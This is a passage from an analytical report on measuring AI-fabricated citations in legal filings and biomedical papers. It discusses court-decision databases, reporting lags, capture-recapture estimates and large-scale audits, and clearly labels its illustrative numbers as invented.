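decisions listed = filings × share written with AI × share of AI drafts with a fabrication × chance it survives the filer's checking × chance someone in court notices it × chance a decision mentions it × chance a compiler finds the decision

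Only the third factor describes what the assistants write. The table uses invented numbers to show how the total can double in a year while that factor falls from 5% to 4%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, more AI drafting | Year 2, more noticing | Year 2, better searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Written with AI | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| AI drafts with a fabrication | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
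| Survives the filer's checking | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Someone in court notices it | 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 25% |
| A decision mentions it | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A compiler finds the decision | 25% | 25% | 25% | 62.5% |
| **Decisions listed** | **100** | **200** | **200** | **200** |

With more AI drafting, the number of filings that reach a court with a fabrication doubles, from 4,000 to 8,000. In the other two versions of year 2, that number falls to 3,200, so anyone who read the court count as a trend in fabrication would get the direction wrong. The court count would also double if filers stopped checking their drafts, if judges wrote about every fabrication they noticed, or if the courts received 2.5 million filings.

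The formula assumes one decision per filing, which is only roughly true. One entry in Charlotin's database covers two Florida lawsuits. Two other entries, both dated January 23, 2026, appear to concern the same federal lawsuit in Maryland, with the defendant's name spelled differently.

### How fast the database has grown

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin started the database in April 2025 and finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The table lists totals from Robert, Charlotin's own page, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

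| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

From May 17 to October 10, 2026, Charlotin added 729 decisions in 146 days, or about 5.0 a day. He then added 150 in the 44 days to November 23, or about 3.4 a day. The slowdown may be smaller than it looks, because the last total comes from a news article and may have been several days old by publication. If that total dated from November 13, the rate would be 4.4 a day.

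These rates measure how quickly the compiler adds decisions, so a 2024 decision that a reader reports today counts as an addition today. Measuring how often courts issue these decisions requires the decision dates.

Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, or 5.1, 4.8, 4.1 and 2.2 per day. These counts must go by the date of the decision. If they went by the date of entry, the database would have held 2,217 decisions at the end of September (2,334 minus 117), but it held only 2,184 on October 10.

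The same database can suggest a rise or a fall, depending on the periods compared. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted 524 US decisions from 2025 and 668 from 2026 up to July 27, and expected the sharp rise to continue. The yearly comparison was accurate, but worldwide quarterly figures now suggest that the peak had already passed.

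The steep rise during 2025 is easier to interpret. The database had 15 decisions from 2023, 53 from 2024 and 622 from 2025 when eDiscovery Today considered whether people had simply become better at finding them. It argued against this explanation because better searching would also have turned up many more decisions from the earlier years. That is a good argument about compilers, who can search old decisions at any time, but a weaker one about judges and opposing lawyers, because few people go back to check the citations in a 2023 brief. If nobody noticed a fabrication then, there is no decision for a compiler to find.

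### Late entry of recent decisions

Some decisions reach the database months after the court issued them, so the most recent quarters always look too low at first. The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 decisions on December 29, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). About 230 of the 944, or a quarter, were therefore not yet in the database, though courts may have issued some of those in the last few days of December.

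A few decisions take much longer to enter the counts. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* reported 43 US decisions from before 2025 as of October 2025, and Langham's figures included 48 by July 2026. But most late entries seem to arrive within several months. Langham counted 208 US decisions from 2025 that involved lawyers, and Vaquill counted 207 in October 2026, so this group had stopped growing.

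Late entry could easily explain the drop from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The two quarters would be equal if 59 third-quarter decisions had not yet been entered, which would make the current count 86% complete. The fourth quarter would need a much larger correction. Matching the third quarter's pace would take about 221 decisions between October 1 and November 23, so the current count of 117 would have to be only 53% complete.

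Some of this catching up has already happened. On October 10 the database had 2,184 decisions of any date, and it now has 2,217 from before October alone. At least 33 of the 150 most recent additions therefore date from September or earlier.

With counts this small, two quarters with the same underlying rate could easily differ by 30 or 40 decisions by chance, so the drop from 462 to 435 is little evidence that the rate fell. The drop from 462 to 376 is harder to attribute to chance alone, but late entry could account for part or all of it.

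The evidence is clearer that the rapid growth of 2025 has ended. Even if 25% of the third-quarter decisions are still missing, the final count would be about 500, not far above the first quarter's 462.

### Whether better models explain the fall

According to Robert, Charlotin attributes the fall, if it is real, largely to better AI models and tools. This would be good news, because it would mean the third factor in the formula had dropped.

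The count's history is a reason for caution about using it to infer how often models fabricate citations. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT's default free models fabricated a much smaller share of citations in mid-2024 than in 2023, yet the number of listed decisions rose more than tenfold from 2024 to 2025. Growth in AI use, or in the attention courts paid to the problem, must have outweighed the improvement. A decline in either could also lower the count without any change in the models.

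The newest model tested, GPT-5.1 from late 2025, did worse than the best GPT-4o model, and Liu and colleagues conclude that free and low-cost models are probably not improving on legal citations. Court decisions also lag behind filings. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a lawyer filed a brief about three months before the court questioned its citations in December 2025, and the court imposed a sanction in February 2026. With a similar delay, decisions from the summer of 2026 would concern filings from early 2026, when GPT-5.1 was still recent.

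Charlotin could still be right, because the tests do not cover paid products or models released in 2026. But if better models are the main cause, they must have improved faster than AI drafting has spread. Stanford researchers already found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

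People may also be checking their drafts more carefully. *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* argues that sanctions have given lawyers a much stronger incentive to do so, but notes that no bar survey tracks whether they do. The database allows a weak test. If fear of professional discipline had made lawyers more careful, their share of the decisions should have fallen, since self-represented litigants have no law license to lose. In Langham's figures, that share barely changed, from 40% of US decisions in 2025 to 38% in 2026. However, this test would not detect an improvement that affected both groups equally.

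### Errors that no longer lead to a decision

The count would also fall if courts noticed fewer of the errors. Elrod (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, said that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in the *Fletcher* brief. For instance, the brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanction that the court in that case had upheld.

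Errors like the one about *Lewis* are harder to notice than invented cases. Garner expects that as tools improve, the errors most likely to remain will be of this older kind, such as a quotation shortened in a way that changes its meaning. In that case, the number of decisions could fall even if the number of filings with hallucinated material did not.

Judges may also notice a fabrication and write little about it. Bloomberg Government reports that judges complain the issue distracts them from the merits of their cases. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which a dissenting Seventh Circuit judge found "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" in one brief and wanted sanctions. The majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence".

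A brief reminder like that may not qualify a decision for the database, because Charlotin includes a decision only if the court addresses the use of AI in "more than a passing reference". As fake citations become routine, judges may write less about them, and the database would then omit a larger share of the decisions.

Other changes would push the count up. More judges are criticizing lawyers who fail to point out fake citations in an opponent's filing, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief with hallucinated citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, because that side should have caught the errors itself (Clio, *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*). Such rulings give lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations and tell the court what they find.

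### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could check, but most of the checks require data from outside the database.

| Explanation for the fall | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Late entry | The date on which each decision entered the database |
| Better models | Results from the same legal prompts, put to current products every few months |
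| More careful users | AI drafts compared with the versions that people filed |
| Subtler errors | A full check of quotations and legal claims in random samples of filings |
| Judges who write less | Fabrications in those samples, compared with the decisions in the same cases |

Late entry is the easiest problem to check for. Charlotin offers the database as a download, so anyone could save a copy each week and see how much the count for each past month grows. After a year, researchers could estimate how complete a quarter's count usually is after 54 days and correct the latest figures.

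The database also records the type of each error. If models now fabricate less but still misrepresent real cases, the share of decisions about invented cases should fall while the share about false quotations and misrepresentation rises. Such a shift would support the idea that errors have become subtler, but it would not show how many subtler errors courts miss.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) credits Oliver Roberts with a proposal to make US courts report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the federal courts. He wants better data on how common the problem is. With mandatory reports, the count would no longer depend on the compiler's search, but sanctions are only a small part of what the current database covers. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in Vaquill's count, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment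 of more than a dollar. A register of sanctions would probably leave out most cases that ended with a warning.

### Comparisons with all cases filed

Clio, which sells legal software including AI research tools, reports about 955 US cases with a documented hallucination among roughly 40 million filed since January 2023. It puts this at one in 41,000, or about 0.002%, and calls hallucinations "extraordinarily rare" as a percentage of filings.

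The numerator of 955 US cases was already out of date. An earlier version of the text on LexBlog gives the same figure alongside a worldwide total of about 1,400. Clio's later version raises the worldwide total to about 1,600 but keeps the US figure at 955. At the start of June 2026, when the worldwide total was still below 1,600, the US figure was 1,058, according to the UNC Law Library. By October, the US figure was 1,492. Updating the numerator would not change the result much, since even 1,492 in 40 million is about one in 27,000.

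The larger problem is that the two numbers measure different things. The numerator includes only fabrications that someone noticed, a court discussed and Charlotin found, while the denominator includes every case, even those in which nobody used AI or cited any legal authority. Clio acknowledges that some fabrications go uncaught and that the rate among AI-assisted filings must be much higher. Correcting for both problems could give a very different answer.

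For example, Clio estimates that the 40 million cases contain about 200 million filings, which gives one documented hallucination per 209,000 filings. Suppose that only a tenth of those filings cite cases and that a fifth of those were written with AI, which leaves 4 million. Suppose also that only one in 20 filings with a fabrication enters the database, so the true number is 19,100 instead of 955. The rate is then about 0.5% of AI-assisted filings with citations, or one in 209. All three assumptions are invented, but together they raise the rate a thousandfold.

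Even the corrected figure would describe documents after people had checked them or failed to, so it would not be an assistant's hallucination rate. If filers removed nine in ten fabrications before filing, about 5% of the AI drafts would have contained one.

### How many cases nobody sees

People who know the database well disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) similarly calls the 719 cases it found "just a drop in the ocean" of US litigation. It expects the proportion to stay small even with undetected cases included, but does not estimate their number.

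The UNC librarian who read many of the decisions was more worried, because the public sees a case only when someone got caught and the court reported it. Elrod also wrote in February 2026 that the problem was getting worse, citing Charlotin's count, which then had 239 US cases involving lawyers, and a list of 11 such cases from lower courts in the Fifth Circuit. This is good evidence of a growing burden on judges, but it also covers only cases that were caught and reported.

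Court counts miss some fabrications that lawyers catch, because no judge has reason to write about them. Clio recounts an anecdote about a lawyer who found hallucinated citations in an opponent's brief and told the opponent privately. The opponent threatened to seek sanctions if the accusation proved false, then filed a corrected brief about a week later without acknowledging the errors.

Charlotin's view is hard to dispute as a statement about litigation as a whole. Even if there were 100 filings with fabrications for every US decision in the database, the total would be about 149,000, less than 0.1% of Clio's 200 million filings. But a judge assessing an AI-drafted brief needs to know the rate among such briefs, and the database has no information about those without errors. The number of undetected cases also matters more to the people affected than the percentage, since a single unnoticed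 fabrication can influence a ruling.

### Estimating the missing decisions from overlapping lists

When two lists cover the same subject, statisticians can use their overlap to estimate how many items are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is:

total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number of items on both lists

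On June 5, 2026, the UNC librarian found 889 decisions with Lexis's older notice about unverifiable citations and 797 with Westlaw's. Nobody has published the overlap, so estimating the total number of such decisions requires assuming one. If 700 decisions carried both notices, Westlaw flagged about 79% of the decisions on Lexis's list. If it also flagged that share of all such decisions, its 797 would imply a total of about 1,012. With an overlap of 600, the total would be about 1,181.

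The lower estimate is doubtful because Charlotin had 1,058 US decisions at about the same time, more than the formula's total of 1,012. His rules differ from the publishers', so this does not prove the estimate wrong. But if the three sources covered the same kind of decision, an overlap above about 670 would be inconsistent with his count under this method.

The method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make a decision more likely to be on the other. Lexis and Westlaw almost certainly do not meet this condition. Editors at both companies will notice an opinion that spends several pages on a lawyer's fake cases, but both may overlook a footnote about one false quotation. The overlap then consists mostly of the more noticeable decisions, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

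A second invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 800 of 2,000 decisions discuss the fabrication prominently and the other 1,200 only briefly. Each company flags 90% of the prominent decisions and 10% of the others, or 840 in total. About 660 decisions will be on both lists, so the formula estimates a total of 1,069. The estimate misses nearly half of the decisions, although the lists and their overlap look much like the real ones.

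The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap may be small for reasons unrelated to missed decisions. This happens if each company has decisions that the other lacks, or if one applies its notice more broadly.

Adding Charlotin's database as a third list would let researchers estimate some of the dependence between pairs of lists. It wouldn't solve the problem completely, because the people who send him decisions may well find them on Lexis or Westlaw. A list based on a keyword search has another bias, because courts can evidently discuss a fake citation at length without using the keywords. Garner searched Westlaw for "artificial" in the same paragraph as words beginning with "hallucinate" and got 475 decisions in late July, far fewer than the 797 that already carried Westlaw's notice in June.

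Even a perfect estimate would count decisions, not filings. Capture-recapture cannot estimate how many fabrications nobody noticed, because those cannot appear on any of these lists. Counting them requires checking the filings themselves.

### What the counts establish

The decisions show that fabricated citations reach courts in many countries and in ordinary disputes. Among US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that contract cases were most common (135), followed by tort (76), civil rights (68) and employment (61). These figures do not show that contract lawyers are especially careless, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers produce in each field.

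Court counts also show what forms the errors take. Invented cases are the most common, ahead of misrepresentation and false quotations. Researchers designing a test of legal assistants can use these categories to make sure it covers errors that have caused trouble in court. Liu and colleagues did this when they built LePhantomCite.

The counts are fairly informative about who gets caught. Of the 1,492 US entries in October 2026, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. About 20 involved neither, and some of those concerned judges or expert witnesses. The entry for an Indian case from January 2026 lists a judge as the party that used AI and records four fabricated authorities. The country totals depend heavily on access to court records. The United States accounts for 68% of all entries, but Charlotin told Robert that his coverage there is especially strong because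 the information is easier to get.

The database gives a minimum. Courts worldwide had issued roughly 2,300 decisions about hallucinated material by late November 2026. Some entries are duplicates or rest on weak evidence that AI was involved, but even if that were true of one in ten, about 2,100 would remain.

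## Scans of whole collections of court filings

Researchers can look for fabrications that nobody noticed by checking every filing in a collection or a random sample of them. Two large studies from 2026 did this. One counted defective citations and the other looked for signs of AI drafting, so neither directly measured how often AI puts invented cases into court documents.

### A steady 6% of defective citations

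In *A Typology of Typos*, Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), roughly 6% of the citations were defective across all years, including those before generative AI, and the researchers detected no spike. They offer two explanations: people make many citation errors themselves, and those errors are very hard to distinguish from hallucinations in so many documents.

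Software has to check the citations at this scale. Some of the 6% may be valid citations that failed because the software misread a digit on a scanned page or because the index lacked the case. CourtListener, for example, lacked the case for about a tenth of the citations in the Princeton team's older briefs.

Smaller studies in which people read the flagged citations suggest lower error rates. The Princeton team listed 17 mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the older briefs. If all 17 came from the 390 excerpts used to test detectors, they make up a little over 1% of the citations in those excerpts. This is a minimum, because the team found mistakes only where an AI agent had raised a flag.

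Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports on a Canadian audit of judges' own citations. The legal research company Courtready.ca scanned nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions published between January 2025 and August 2026. Its software compared the name of each cited case with the case's neutral citation, a code the court assigns to each ruling. Staff then read both the decision and the ruling the code led to. They found 38 wrong codes in 38 decisions, or about 1.5% of those scanned.

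If judges got 6% of citations wrong, about 71% of decisions with 20 citations would contain at least one error. The Canadian figure is much lower, partly because the audit looked for only one kind of mistake and people removed the false alarms. Judges may also proofread more carefully than litigants. The company's co-founder reported the errors to the court partly out of concern that readers would blame them on AI.

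People have also invented citations without AI. Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 case in the federal court in Puerto Rico that discussed a made-up citation, though they describe such fabrications as rare before language models.

### When a faulty citation still works

Sobel's team holds that a citation must be both "referentially valid," meaning that it effectively refers to an existing authority, and "propositionally valid," meaning that it describes that authority defensibly. Fabrications fail the first requirement and misrepresentations fail the second.

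The first test is looser than requiring an exact match with an index. "Plyer v. Doe", one of the misspellings in the older briefs, still leads a reader to *Plyler v. Doe*. The team argues that earlier scholarship focused on whether citations describe their sources correctly and overlooked how often technically imperfect citations work in practice.

The team also argues that hallucinations have the same form as other citation errors. An example from Liu and colleagues shows why this is plausible. In a Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A chatbot can make this kind of error, and so can a person who copies from the wrong line of their notes. Sobel's team concludes that courts should not treat an error differently because AI produced it, but judges disagree on this.

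The argument is convincing about how a single citation looks, but researchers can also try to correct the citation. If changing one digit leads to the named case, a slip is the most likely explanation. A slip is much less plausible if no index has a case with that name and no small correction produces a match. Such a failure is evidence of AI use but not proof, because the case could be missing from the indexes or a person could have made it up.

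### How thousands of fabrications can leave no spike

The absence of a spike is consistent with the more than 2,000 court decisions about AI-fabricated material that Hicks mentions, because those cases are a tiny share of all filings.

Suppose courts receive a million filings in a year with 20 citations each, or 20 million citations. If 6% of those are defective, that makes 1.2 million defective citations. If 5,000 filings also contain five invented citations each, they add 25,000 defective citations and raise the rate by 0.125 percentage points. The other rows below apply the same calculation to larger numbers of filings.

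| Filings with five invented citations | Share of all filings | Invented citations | Total defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 6.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 25,000 | 6.125% |
| 20,000 | 2% | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| 40,000 | 4% | 200,000 | 7.0% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 500,000 | 8.5% |

The effect is even smaller if filings cite more cases. Legal software company Filevine's page *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* describes a review of 68 filings from lawyers whose citations judges had questioned. The filings contained 2,073 citations, about 30 each. If every filing had 30 citations, the 25,000 invented ones would add only 0.08 points.

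A rise of 0.125 percentage points would be larger than random variation, which moves the yearly rate by about 0.01 points in a sample of 20 million citations, or up to 0.05 if the defective citations cluster heavily in the same filings. Changes in the documents or the index are a bigger problem. If the share of sound citations missing from the index rose from 5% to 5.2%, this would add more apparent defects than the 25,000 invented citations.

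The mix of people filing documents has also changed. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million non-prisoner federal civil cases, found that the share filed by self-represented litigants rose from about 11% historically to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. If these litigants make more citation errors than lawyers, the total could rise without any hallucinations. A larger index could lower the total at the same time.

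Suppose such changes move the measured rate by up to half a percentage point between years. A scan could then detect the increase if one filing in 25 contained five invented citations, which would add a full point, but not if only one in 200 did. For a real scan, researchers could estimate the smallest increase they could detect from how much the rate varied in the years before ChatGPT.

Even a large number of fabrications could go undetected if they replace human errors instead of adding to them. In the Princeton team's test, GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its legal citations and the best GPT-4o model 1.23%. If a third of filings took all their citations from GPT-5.1 and the rest kept an error rate of 6%, the overall error rate would be about 6.2%. With the GPT-4o model, it would fall to 4.4%. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the drafts and that the two studies count similar errors,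 which is only roughly true.

The total could therefore stay flat while the errors became more serious. A reader can often find the right case despite a misspelled name or a wrong digit, but an invented case doesn't exist to be found. The 6% finding is good evidence against a large number of fabrications on top of the usual errors, but weak evidence about how many fabrications there are.

### Signs of AI drafting in state courts

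*Detection Objection* (2026), a study by Stanford researchers, examines the text of filings instead of their citations. It covers complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from four state courts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, more than a third of the 2026 complaints that the team examined in Santa Clara County, California, showed signs of AI drafting, compared with almost none in 2022.

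The rise was steepest among people without lawyers. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that 19% of the Santa Clara complaints they filed in 2024 had signs of AI, and 72% in 2026. About a third of the complaints filed by lawyers also had such signs. If self-represented litigants filed one complaint in ten, lawyers would have filed about four-fifths of the complaints with signs of AI, even though self-represented litigants make up most of the US entries in Charlotin's database.

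Software that detects AI writing looks for statistical differences from human writing. This is harder with legal documents because they use a narrower vocabulary and repeat standard passages, and commercial detectors may not have been trained on legal writing. The Stanford team found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The share of filings a detector flags therefore can't be interpreted without evidence of how accurately it classifies similar documents at the same setting.

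The team built PhantomDocket, a benchmark that combines a set of comparison documents with nearly 1,000 filings from Charlotin's cases in which judges had flagged fake citations. The team reasoned that AI must have helped write the flagged filings, so they could serve as known examples of AI drafting. Two existing detectors, Pangram and EditLens, either failed on these filings or needed extensive tuning.

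The team then developed ScoreMix, which uses detector scores to estimate the share of filings that look more like the hallucinated filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. An invented example with a true AI share of 35% shows how this kind of calibration can help. It uses the same correction formula as the earlier examples of hallucination detectors.

| Detector setting | Known AI filings flagged | Pre-ChatGPT filings flagged | New filings flagged | Corrected estimate |
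|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.5% | 17.8% | 35% |
| Medium | 80% | 4% | 30.6% | 35% |
| Loose | 99% | 60% | 73.7% | 35% |

The share of new filings flagged varies about fourfold across detector settings, but the estimate stays the same because it accounts for how the detector behaves on the known filings at each setting. This works only if the known AI filings resemble the AI-assisted filings in the new collection, and the older filings resemble the new ones written without AI.

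### Calibration on filings that someone caught

The hallucinated filings in PhantomDocket are not a random sample of AI-assisted documents. A person who leaves a fake case in a brief has probably not edited the rest of the text much, so the AI style in these filings may be unusually strong. A lawyer who rewrites a chatbot's draft and checks each case is less likely to appear in Charlotin's database and may produce text much harder to detect.

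This would make the estimate too low. In the example, the detector at its medium setting flags 80% of the known AI filings. If it flags only 50% of AI-assisted filings in general, a flagged share of 30.6% means that about 58% of filings are AI-assisted, not 35%. The Stanford researchers describe their estimates as conservative.

Other biases could make the estimate too high. Some of the supposedly AI-written filings may have human authors. Filevine started with 1,314 potential cases in which judges had identified problems linked to admitted or suspected AI use, and narrowed these to 103 federal cases involving lawyers. In nine of the 103, the court found no AI hallucination, usually because the problem was a misquotation or an accidental misattribution. Law360 Canada (2026) reports that in 29 of 111 Canadian decisions on fictitious citations, the court did not conclusively establish where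 the citations came from.

If humans had written 9% of the known AI filings in the example, the detector would appear to recognize about 73% of AI text instead of 80%, and the estimate would rise from 35% to about 38%. Contamination at that level would affect the estimate less than a large difference between edited and unedited drafts would.

Fake citations probably occur mostly in briefs and motions, which argue points of law, but the study measured complaints, which mainly set out facts. If the comparison documents contained too few filings by self-represented litigants, the method could also partly detect writing by people without legal training.

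Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* raises a related concern about AI detectors and self-represented litigants. It cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers, and a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Calibration can correct an average error rate, but the correction fails if the mix of authors or the amount of editing changes over time.

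A sample from federal courts is consistent with the Stanford study. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that researchers from MIT and the University of Southern California ran 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints through Pangram. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. Among later complaints, the flagged share rose from 1.0% to 3.5%, then 10.5%, and reached 18.0% in early 2026.

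These percentages are consistent with samples of 200 complaints per period. If so, the early 2026 figure is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Pangram flagged one of the 800 older complaints, which suggests very few false alarms, so most of the increase is probably real. We can't tell from the sample how much AI writing Pangram misses. If it detects half, the true share in early 2026 would be about 36%.

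### From AI drafting to fabrication

The share of filings written with AI does not measure how many contain a fabrication. A chatbot may have corrected the grammar of a complaint that cites no cases, or a lawyer may have checked every citation in an AI draft. Pfefferkorn, who was not involved in the Stanford study, told Focal News that AI use by itself "doesn't imply anything about quality".

Text detectors also miss uses of AI that don't affect the wording. Someone who asks a chatbot for cases but writes the brief themselves can copy in a fabricated citation, and no text detector would flag the document. Hicks reports that 96% of summer associates, law students with temporary jobs at firms, said in a 2026 survey that they used AI at work.

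*The New Pro Se* (2026) compared the outcomes of federal complaints with and without signs of AI text. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged complaints did not win more often. They were substantially more likely to come from first-time filers, whose cases may have been weaker to begin with. The gap does not show that AI text contained more errors, because courts dismiss complaints for many reasons.

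Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, expects AI to help some litigants who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. He also worries about unreliable arguments that cite real cases. Neither a text detector nor a citation lookup would identify such arguments.

Still, if AI drafting is common, even a low fabrication rate could produce many more bad filings than courts report. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that 12.5 million civil cases were filed in US state courts in 2023. If one case in 20 included an AI-drafted filing with case citations, and 1% of those filings contained a fabrication, there would be 6,250 bad filings a year, over four times the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database as of October 2026. Both percentages are invented, because the published studies measure neither.

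### What a decisive audit would need

A decisive audit would start with a random sample of briefs and motions filed before and after ChatGPT's release, including filings in state courts and by people without lawyers. If 0.5% of filings contain a fabrication, a sample of 400 would include only two on average, with about a 13% chance of including none. To estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, researchers would need about 19,000 filings from each period.

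Software could do the first round of lookups, but researchers would then have to search several indexes and try to repair each citation that failed. Whoever makes the final judgment should not know when the document was filed, since they might be quicker to call a recent error a fabrication. Repairing citations would also make the scan far more sensitive. If only 0.1% of citations were beyond repair before ChatGPT, the 25,000 fabricated citations in the earlier example would more than double that rate, to 0.225%.

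Lawyers would need to read the opinions cited in a smaller random subsample, including citations that passed the software check, and verify the quotations and descriptions.

Access to documents is a major obstacle. Filevine limited its review to federal filings because state ones were harder to get, but 12 of its 103 cases still involved sealed, redacted or inaccessible documents. Liu and colleagues note that the federal records system charges by the page and that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query. Looking up cases would be easier in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly all decisions since 2001, but researchers would still need to get the filings.

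A rise in irreparable citations after 2022 would be strong evidence that AI was responsible, but to calculate a rate for AI-assisted filings, the audit would also need to identify which filings people wrote with AI. Researchers could confidentially ask a sample of filers which tools they used and request their original drafts. By comparing the drafts with the filed versions, they could also measure how many fabrications people remove before filing. No published study appears to have done this for court filings.

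## Fabricated references in scientific papers

References in scientific papers are much easier to audit than citations in court filings. Millions of papers are free to download, most references give a title that software can look up, and public indexes cover most of the literature. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published an audit in The Lancet of about 2.5 million biomedical papers.

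### How the Lancet audit worked

The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and spanned January 1, 2023, to February 18, 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) gives the totals as 2,471,758 papers and 125,615,773 references. Topaz's team kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number assigned to each article in the PubMed index, and left out the other 23%.

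CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the next steps. Software retrieved the record for each identifier and measured how closely it matched the details in the reference. Mismatched references then went through a series of filters, including an AI step to set aside harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. The software searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work, and as an ordinary error (a real paper with the wrong identifier) if any of them did.

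The team validated the method on 500 records and estimated its precision at 91%. At that precision, about 360 of the 4,046 references it counted as fabricated were real, or one false alarm for every 270,000 references checked. The false alarm rate could be this low because a reference had to fail every step before it counted. The same strictness may have let many fabrications through, and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the validation did not estimate recall. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, also complained that the letter omitted considerable detail about the methods.

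### One in 24,000 references, one in 880 papers

The 4,046 fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers. About one in 24,000 of the references checked was fabricated, but one in 880 papers contained at least one, because the average paper had 39 references to check. The rate rose steeply over the three years.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
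|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (fourth quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The last column counts fabricated references, not papers, as explained by Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library. One paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000, so the affected papers in early 2026 averaged 1.6 fabricated references each. If papers in every period had 39 references to check, about one reference in 98,000 was fabricated in 2023, and about one in 6,900 in early 2026.

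False alarms don't explain the increase. At a steady rate, they would add about 1.5 references per 10,000 papers in every period. Removing them would cut the 2023 figure from 4 to 2.5 and barely change the latest one, so the true proportional increase would be larger.

Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 57% more than the 10.6 for other papers. But reviews tend to have longer reference lists. If they cite 57% more works than other papers do, their references are no more likely to be fabricated.

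### References without an identifier

An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to it could enter the audit only with another paper's identifier attached. A chatbot may have made up an identifier that belongs to a real paper, or a publisher's software may have matched the reference to the wrong article. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suspects that such software mismatches are common, since few journals ask authors for identifiers. If so, the audit excluded many invented references because they had no identifier.

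The same reader points to a 2025 materials science paper, which PubMed does not cover. At least nine of its references, including one attributed to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", appear to be hallucinated and have plausible DOIs that do not resolve.

The audit left out about 28.5 million references. If one in 1,000 of these is fabricated, there are about 28,500 more fabrications, seven times the published total.

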